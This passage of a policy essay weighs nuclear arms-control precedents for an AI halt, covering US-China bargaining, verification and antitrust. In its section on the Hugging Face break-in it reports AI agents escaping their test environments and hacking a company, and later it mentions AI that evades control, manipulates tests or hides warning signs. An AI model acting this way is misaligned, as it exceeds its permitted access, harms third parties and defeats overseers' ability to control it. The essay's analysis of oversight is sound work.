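Even a working inspection system would go unused unless governments wanted a halt. Afina and Lewis argue that deep fear of nuclear war was one of the main motives for creating the IAEA and the NPT, and that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that this fear was well founded.

Horowitz and Kahn argue in AI Frontiers that the value of the bomb is all or nothing, because even an old and crude one changes how other countries treat its owner. AI, they say, becomes more useful by degrees, so no single event shows governments that the world has changed.

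Gradual progress makes it harder to agree on where to stop, because the next step never looks much more dangerous than the last. But it could also make an agreement easier to keep, because a small violation would bring only a small gain. In Coe and Vaynman's model, less monitoring is needed when the gain from a violation is smaller. That advantage would disappear if one more small step could produce a superintelligence.

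The nuclear record also shows that a terrible demonstration does not lead quickly to restraint. The Baruch Plan came within a year of Hiroshima and failed. The Partial Test Ban Treaty came 18 years after Hiroshima, the NPT after 23, and the first limits on American and Soviet missiles after 27. Most of these agreements also followed more recent scares, such as the fallout from the Bravo test, the Cuban missile crisis and China's first bomb. Meanwhile, the superpowers built thousands of warheads.

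Governments have occasionally acted before a danger arrived. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons from orbit before anyone had stationed one there. But everyone already knew what such a weapon could do, and neither superpower gave up much by keeping it out of orbit. Advocates of an AI halt want agreement before any catastrophe, on a technology that governments value highly, and none of the main nuclear treaties is a precedent for that.

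### The Hugging Face break-in and its effects

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident". OpenAI has also called it a "warning shot". Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

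The break-in makes Afina and Lewis's statement about evidence look dated, but it does not refute it. OpenAI had instructed the model to attempt advanced attacks as part of the test, according to SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, so the incident reveals little about what AI systems would do without such instructions. It does show that a leading company failed to keep its agents inside a test, which is evidence for the kind of failure advocates of a halt fear, though on a scale far below catastrophe.

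The closest nuclear parallel to the attack on Hugging Face is the Bravo test of 1954, which also went well beyond what its designers expected and prompted calls to stop testing. The first test ban treaty followed nine years later. The same delay would put the first AI treaty in 2035. It may take even longer, because fallout threatened people's health, whereas most people could ignore the attack on Hugging Face.

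Official responses so far have been modest. According to SAN, two lawmakers in Washington proposed making companies keep a way to slow down or switch off their strongest AI systems. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed their employees' call for tools to pace AI development. Fortune explains that companies want government-backed rules because any company that slowed down alone would fall behind. President Trump has resisted a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage. None of these responses supports a halt.

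The American public is more worried than these responses suggest. In October, 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, far more than said the same about competing with China. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent were concerned about a possible threat to human survival, although Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others.

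It is less clear that voters would support a halt. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Yet *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. These views are consistent if voters think companies can keep improving AI and stop short of superintelligence. MIRI's drafters deny that anyone knows how to do this safely, and they would have to persuade the public of that to turn concern about superintelligence into support for their treaty.

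Chatham House suggests that lasting rules on AI may come only after a crisis, once doing nothing is worse for governments than cooperating. The essay on Whole-Lab Inspection also expects political will to come from a shock, such as mass unemployment or terrorists acquiring new weapons. Advocates of a halt cannot safely rely on this, because the crisis would have to be severe enough to change governments' minds and mild enough to leave time to act. Vaynman argues in a later book that the uncertainty created by new leaders or social unrest at home can also make arms control possible, and the INF Treaty did follow a change of leadership in Moscow.

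Either kind of opening might be short, so it would help to have inspection methods ready. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the monitoring system for the comprehensive test ban. Daley recommends similar joint tests for AI, starting unofficially if necessary, but in short cycles, because methods that took twenty years would arrive too late.

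## Whether the United States and China can bargain as the United States and the Soviet Union did

Inspection methods are useful only if the United States and China agree to a halt, and Chris McGuire doubts they can agree soon. He led American policy on AI and China under President Biden, and before that worked on arms control with Russia. The Council on Foreign Relations published his *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* as Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026. He argues that the superpowers limited strategic weapons only when they were about equally strong or when one had decided it could not win. Neither condition holds in AI, because the United States leads and China still expects to catch up.

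### How equal the superpowers were

The table compares total warheads, including short-range ones, in the year of each agreement. The American figures are official and the Soviet ones are outside estimates.

| Year | Agreement | American warheads | Soviet warheads | American warheads per Soviet warhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | 28,000 | 4,000 | 7 |
| 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | 30,000 | 9,000 | 3 |
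| 1972 | SALT I and ABM Treaty | 27,000 | 15,000 | 1.8 |
| 1974 | Threshold Test Ban Treaty | 29,000 | 17,000 | 1.7 |
| 1987 | INF Treaty | 24,000 | 38,000 | 0.6 |
| 1991 | START I | 19,000 | 29,000 | 0.7 |

The 1963 treaty contradicts the simple rule that only equals make agreements. The United States had more warheads and far more experience of underground testing, the only kind the treaty still allowed. McGuire answers that the limits were identical and that both sides had already tested a great deal. Both had done so above ground, but his answer shifts the argument from the strength of the two countries to the terms of the treaty.

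By 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union were roughly equal in what mattered most, the ability to destroy the other even after absorbing an attack. The Soviet Union had more missile silos and the United States had more than twice as many long-range warheads, so calling them equal meant judging that these advantages cancelled out.

McGuire finds no agreement that made a leader give up its overall advantage, or that stopped a follower from developing a critical technology before it accepted that it had lost. This is a narrower claim than "only between equals". The test ban fits, because the Soviet Union remained free to build missiles and caught up within a decade. The INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States, but McGuire argues that it fits too, because Mikhail Gorbachev had concluded that his country could not afford the race.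 But almost any treaty can fit a rule that takes equal terms as evidence of parity and unequal terms as evidence that one side had accepted defeat. The rule also rests on fewer than ten agreements between one pair of countries.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, an older case, fits McGuire's rule less well. It allowed Japan three-fifths of the battleship tonnage of the United States or Britain. Japan's chief delegate accepted this partly because he thought Japan would lose a building race, as the rule would predict. But the United States also gave up a construction programme that would probably have given it the world's largest fleet. Japan announced in 1934 that it was leaving the treaty.

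A halt on frontier AI would still differ from most of this record, because it would stop China while China thought it could win.

### How far China trails in late 2026

McGuire estimates that American laboratories are six months to a year ahead of Chinese ones. In October, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, put the lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Both estimates agree with test results from Epoch AI and CAISI, in which Chinese models were seven or eight months behind.

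The gap in chips is much larger. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, estimated before the leaders' May summit that China would produce about 2 percent as much AI computing power this year as American firms. The columnist Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, puts the figure at about 4 percent. Chinese developers make up some of the difference by buying, renting or smuggling American chips. According to The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026), Washington also accuses them of "distillation", or training a model on the answers of a stronger one, and China denies it.

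The United States and China are close to equal in models but very unequal in chip production. A halt would freeze both gaps, and the gap in chips might matter more to China. If neither country could train better models, the one with more chips could still run more copies of existing models, and it would restart ahead if the agreement collapsed. MIRI's proposed limit on chip production would preserve most of the American advantage.

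### Why either side might refuse

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who handles much of the AI diplomacy with China, said in May that keeping the American lead in AI was "of utmost importance", and that this lead was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails at all (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Mahmood writes that American policymakers want to extend the lead to as much as two years before negotiating, but that seems to be McGuire's advice rather than government policy, since the two governments were already talking when Mahmood wrote.

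Chinese commentators suspect that a slowdown would lock in American dominance. Thorbecke's *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reports in *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) that experts quoted by China's state-run Global Times said American supporters and opponents of a slowdown are both trying to contain China. Tong Zhao, a specialist in nuclear negotiations at the Carnegie Endowment, says in *MAD problem* that Chinese strategists generally distrust agreements with a technologically superior country.

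China already makes this argument about nuclear weapons. It has roughly 600 warheads, compared with about 3,700 in the American military stockpile, and in August 2025 its foreign ministry called it "neither reasonable nor realistic" to expect China to join American–Russian disarmament talks. McGuire adds that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. His best example of a follower accepting unequal terms is the Soviet Union, but these strategists see it as a warning because they believe its concessions weakened it and contributed to its decline.

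Chinese officials also say that AI is dangerous. A 2021 position paper on military AI listed "strategic miscalculation" and "escalation of conflicts" among its risks. After the September summit, Beijing's official summary said that "AI must be kept under human control". Neither text mentions stopping development. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes both and notes that China also sees AI as a threat to Communist Party rule.

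A calculation shows how the fear of falling behind competes with the fear of AI itself. Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 to either country and losing it −100, while a halt now is worth 20 to the leader and −20 to the follower. Suppose also that both are too optimistic, and the leader puts its own chance of winning at 80 percent while the follower puts its own at 60 percent. The expected value of racing is then 60 for the leader and 20 for the follower, so both refuse a halt.

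Now add a chance *c* that the race ends in a catastrophe worth −1,000 to each. The follower prefers a halt if:

20(1 − *c*) − 1,000*c* < −20

This holds once *c* exceeds about 4 percent, and the leader's threshold is almost the same. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a modest shared belief that catastrophe is possible can outweigh inequality and overconfidence combined. If leaders put the chance of catastrophe near zero, their disagreement over who is ahead determines whether they can reach a bargain.

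### What the diplomacy of 2026 produced

None of the year's main steps was a halt.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Content | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | "Pacing the Frontier" letter from AI company employees | Asks Washington to support tools for controlling the speed of automated AI research | Neither; preparation for a slowdown |
| September | Statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI | Call for slower frontier development | Slowdown, proposed only |
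| 23–25 September | Xi's state visit to Washington | Dialogue on AI; channel for reporting incidents | Neither |
| 29 September | White House accord | Safety controls, oversight teams and outside audits at AI companies | Neither |
| 19 November | Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen | "Minimum guardrails"; humans involved in military decisions | Neither |
| 30 November | Britain's proposed Manchester Compact | Human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks | Neither |

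The company leaders went furthest. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for "pacing the frontier" after AI agents escaped their test environments in several incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. He wants action inside companies, then between companies and governments, and finally worldwide, including China. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht 2026) explains that pacing means choosing how fast development goes, while a pause stops it. Leicht prefers pacing but says that "no one knows what that means" in practice. A government could therefore endorse pacing without agreeing to any particular limit.

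The two governments have agreed mostly to talk. Official talks in Geneva in 2024 had gone badly. According to *MAD problem*, the United States sent technical experts, while China sent political officials who refused to discuss AI safety until Washington lifted its controls on chip exports. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, Xinhua, reports that during Xi's visit in September 2026 the two countries agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for AI-related incidents. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House text is similar but uses the term "Super Intelligence". This is the Trump administration's name for all AI, so the American text does not single out systems smarter than humans. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reports that Beijing called the dialogue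 an "important pathway" for advancing AI, which does not suggest that it is preparing to stop.

In November, Bessent said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other of serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The leaders then met in Shenzhen for their third summit of the year. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed superintelligence without defining it, and that Washington had tightened its chip controls just before the summit.

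Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). This goes beyond a 2024 understanding that covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In May McGuire had predicted that nuclear weapons would be "a class of one", because neither country would give up the benefits of AI in any other military field. The Shenzhen understanding does not yet prove him wrong, because a human can be "involved" by approving a list of targets that a computer has chosen. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

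The White House accord covers American companies, not China. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to have safety teams and outside auditors in place by the end of the month. Mahmood points out that the accord does not legally bind them to do so. Outside auditors could later help verify a slowdown, but the accord does not include one. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to pursue the Manchester Compact during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Its central principle, that humans must stay in control of AI, is close to what China has already endorsed. This makes agreement more likely, but it also suggests that the compact might change little.

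### Widening the lead or stopping first

McGuire would use export controls to change China's expectations. He thinks Washington could extend its lead from eight months to 18 or 24 by closing the gaps that let Chinese companies buy, rent and smuggle American chips. In his view, China would then want limits on American AI badly enough to accept limits on its own, and would comply because it feared what superior American models could detect and do.

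He also says that AI's hacking power doubles every four months. At that rate, an eight-month lead makes American models four times as capable as Chinese ones at hacking, while a lead of 18 to 24 months would make them 23 to 64 times as capable. The larger lead would give China reason to bargain but also reason to panic.

The plan would also take time. If tighter controls held Chinese developers to half the American pace, the lead would grow by one month every two months. It would take 20 months for the lead to reach 18 months, and 32 months for it to reach 24. American companies would have to keep racing throughout. For anyone who thinks superintelligence could arrive within a few years, that wait would span the most dangerous period.

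The nuclear record gives mixed support to the idea that a country will make concessions when it is behind. Gorbachev made concessions as the Soviet position weakened, but only after four decades of competition and a change of leadership. Earlier, being behind led the Soviet Union to arm faster. Stalin hurried to build a bomb while the United States had a monopoly. After the Soviet retreat in the Cuban missile crisis, the diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov told an American counterpart that his country would never let this happen again, and the Soviet arsenal roughly quadrupled in the next decade.

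The United States, as the leader, could instead slow down first. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest in *How to pace the US frontier* starting with American regulation and extending it abroad later. They argue that this would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. It would probably slow China only somewhat, since Chinese developers also do their own research, and the American lead would shrink unless China slowed by as much.

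Nuclear arms control offers a precedent for the leader going first. On 10 June 1963, when the United States was far ahead, Kennedy announced that it would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not either. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on the test ban less than seven weeks later. The United States gave up little by making this promise, because it could still test underground and its spy planes would detect any Soviet test above ground. It would give up more by slowing down its work on AI, and it could not check so easily whether China was doing the same.

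### Threats as leverage

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) concludes that Washington must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal on pacing. A believable threat would make refusal worse for China without requiring the United States to widen its lead first.

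Washington could threaten to restrict trade, which gives it more leverage over Beijing than it ever had over Moscow. When President Carter cut grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1980 over its invasion of Afghanistan, Moscow bought grain from Argentina and others and kept its troops in Afghanistan, and President Reagan lifted the embargo the next year. China depends much more on foreign customers than the Soviet Union did. But the United States also depends on Chinese goods, including the rare earth metals used in motors and electronics, and China restricted exports of these metals in 2025. A serious threat would put these imports at risk, along with the trade truce the two sides agreed to extend at Shenzhen and the roughly $60 billion in tariff cuts they discussed there.

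Thorbecke wants AI safety talks kept separate from trade and the rest of the economic contest, because "existential risks can't become bargaining chips". The Geneva talks support her view, since they failed when Chinese officials made safety conditional on chip exports. Threatening to restrict trade would invite them to do so again. Still, talks that leave trade aside have so far produced only a dialogue and an incident channel, and a halt would require much more of China.

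### Warning signs and brakes

Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks a pact can work without trust. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, points out that neither country gains from AI that copies itself, evades control or helps build biological weapons. She proposes that they agree in advance on signs that such abilities are near. These could include AI systems doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, and unusual jumps in chip use. When the signs appeared, each country would slow or stop specified kinds of development before the dangerous ability arrived.

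This conditional slowdown, which could become a halt, may be easier to sign than an immediate halt, because a government that considers the danger remote would expect never to have to slow down. But the test-ban talks of the 1950s and 1960s stalled repeatedly over what instruments could detect, and warning signs in AI are harder to measure than explosions. A model that can manipulate its tests might also hide the signs.

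The pact would also have to specify when each country must stop. American models would probably show the signs six to 12 months before Chinese ones. If each country had to stop only when its own models did, the United States would wait while China caught up. If both had to stop at once, China would remain behind. A compromise might let China train up to the level of the best American models and then stop, but the United States would give up its lead, which McGuire says no leader has done.

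Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating risky enough that complying is the better choice. That standard may suit a slowdown, in which a cheater gains a few months, but it is too weak for MIRI's purpose of preventing even one breakout.

### Confidence before limits

Lonergan would judge the new dialogue by a more modest standard. She describes it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that helps rivals understand each other and avoid escalating by accident. She does not count it as arms control because it does not restrain AI development and has no verification or enforcement. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* also argues, against McGuire, that talks on reducing risk need not aim at mutual limits.

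Such measures can come before limits. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, weeks before the test ban, and signed an agreement on avoiding collisions at sea within days of SALT I in 1972. McGuire attributes both the hotline and the test ban to the Cuban missile crisis, so the hotline may not have led to the ban. McGuire also says China's leaders have had no comparable experience.

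A channel also helps only if both governments answer it. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI channel could still help sustain a halt by letting governments clear up mistakes, since an agent that escaped from a company's test might look like a government attack. Perry World House sees the best prospects for agreement where AI and nuclear weapons overlap, and considers the old treaty approach unlikely to work among three nuclear "peers".

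MIRI proposes that the United States and China agree to a halt first and that other countries join later. The members would act as a defensive coalition against anyone trying to build a superintelligence. The two powers would need little trust in each other, since each would rely on its own inspectors, but China would have to be a founding member. If the United States and its allies started the coalition without China, they could withhold most of the world's best chips, but China would see the coalition as the containment that Chinese commentators already describe.

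### Companies as parties to restraint

American and Soviet negotiators could promise to limit missiles because their governments owned them. Private companies own the leading AI models, decide when to train new ones and know far more about them than the officials who would negotiate. A treaty would therefore need domestic laws that bind the companies. The companies could also slow down before any treaty existed, whereas no missile contractor could have slowed the Cold War arms race.

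Wagman writes that when the companies leading a race ask for it to slow, it is fair to wonder whether safety also serves their competitive interests, although she finds this much harder to believe after the events of September. Mahmood thinks the White House accord could give an excuse to companies that already want to cut unprofitable spending. Chinese officials have even more reason to question the companies' motives because the companies are American.

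American antitrust law also makes a joint slowdown risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to delay better products could count as one. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the main American car makers for conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled. AI companies would be holding back something they consider dangerous, but that motive might not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the society's argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

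Antitrust law leaves companies several ways to slow down. Each may decide to do so on its own, and they may jointly ask Congress for a law that slows them all. The government can also sponsor an agreement. The Defense Production Act of 1950 gave companies a defence against antitrust claims when they joined a voluntary agreement that the government had approved, and in 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Act to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. A halt imposed by law would not raise the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than agreeing with one another. Antitrust law is therefore mainly an obstacle to the voluntary slowdown that might come first.
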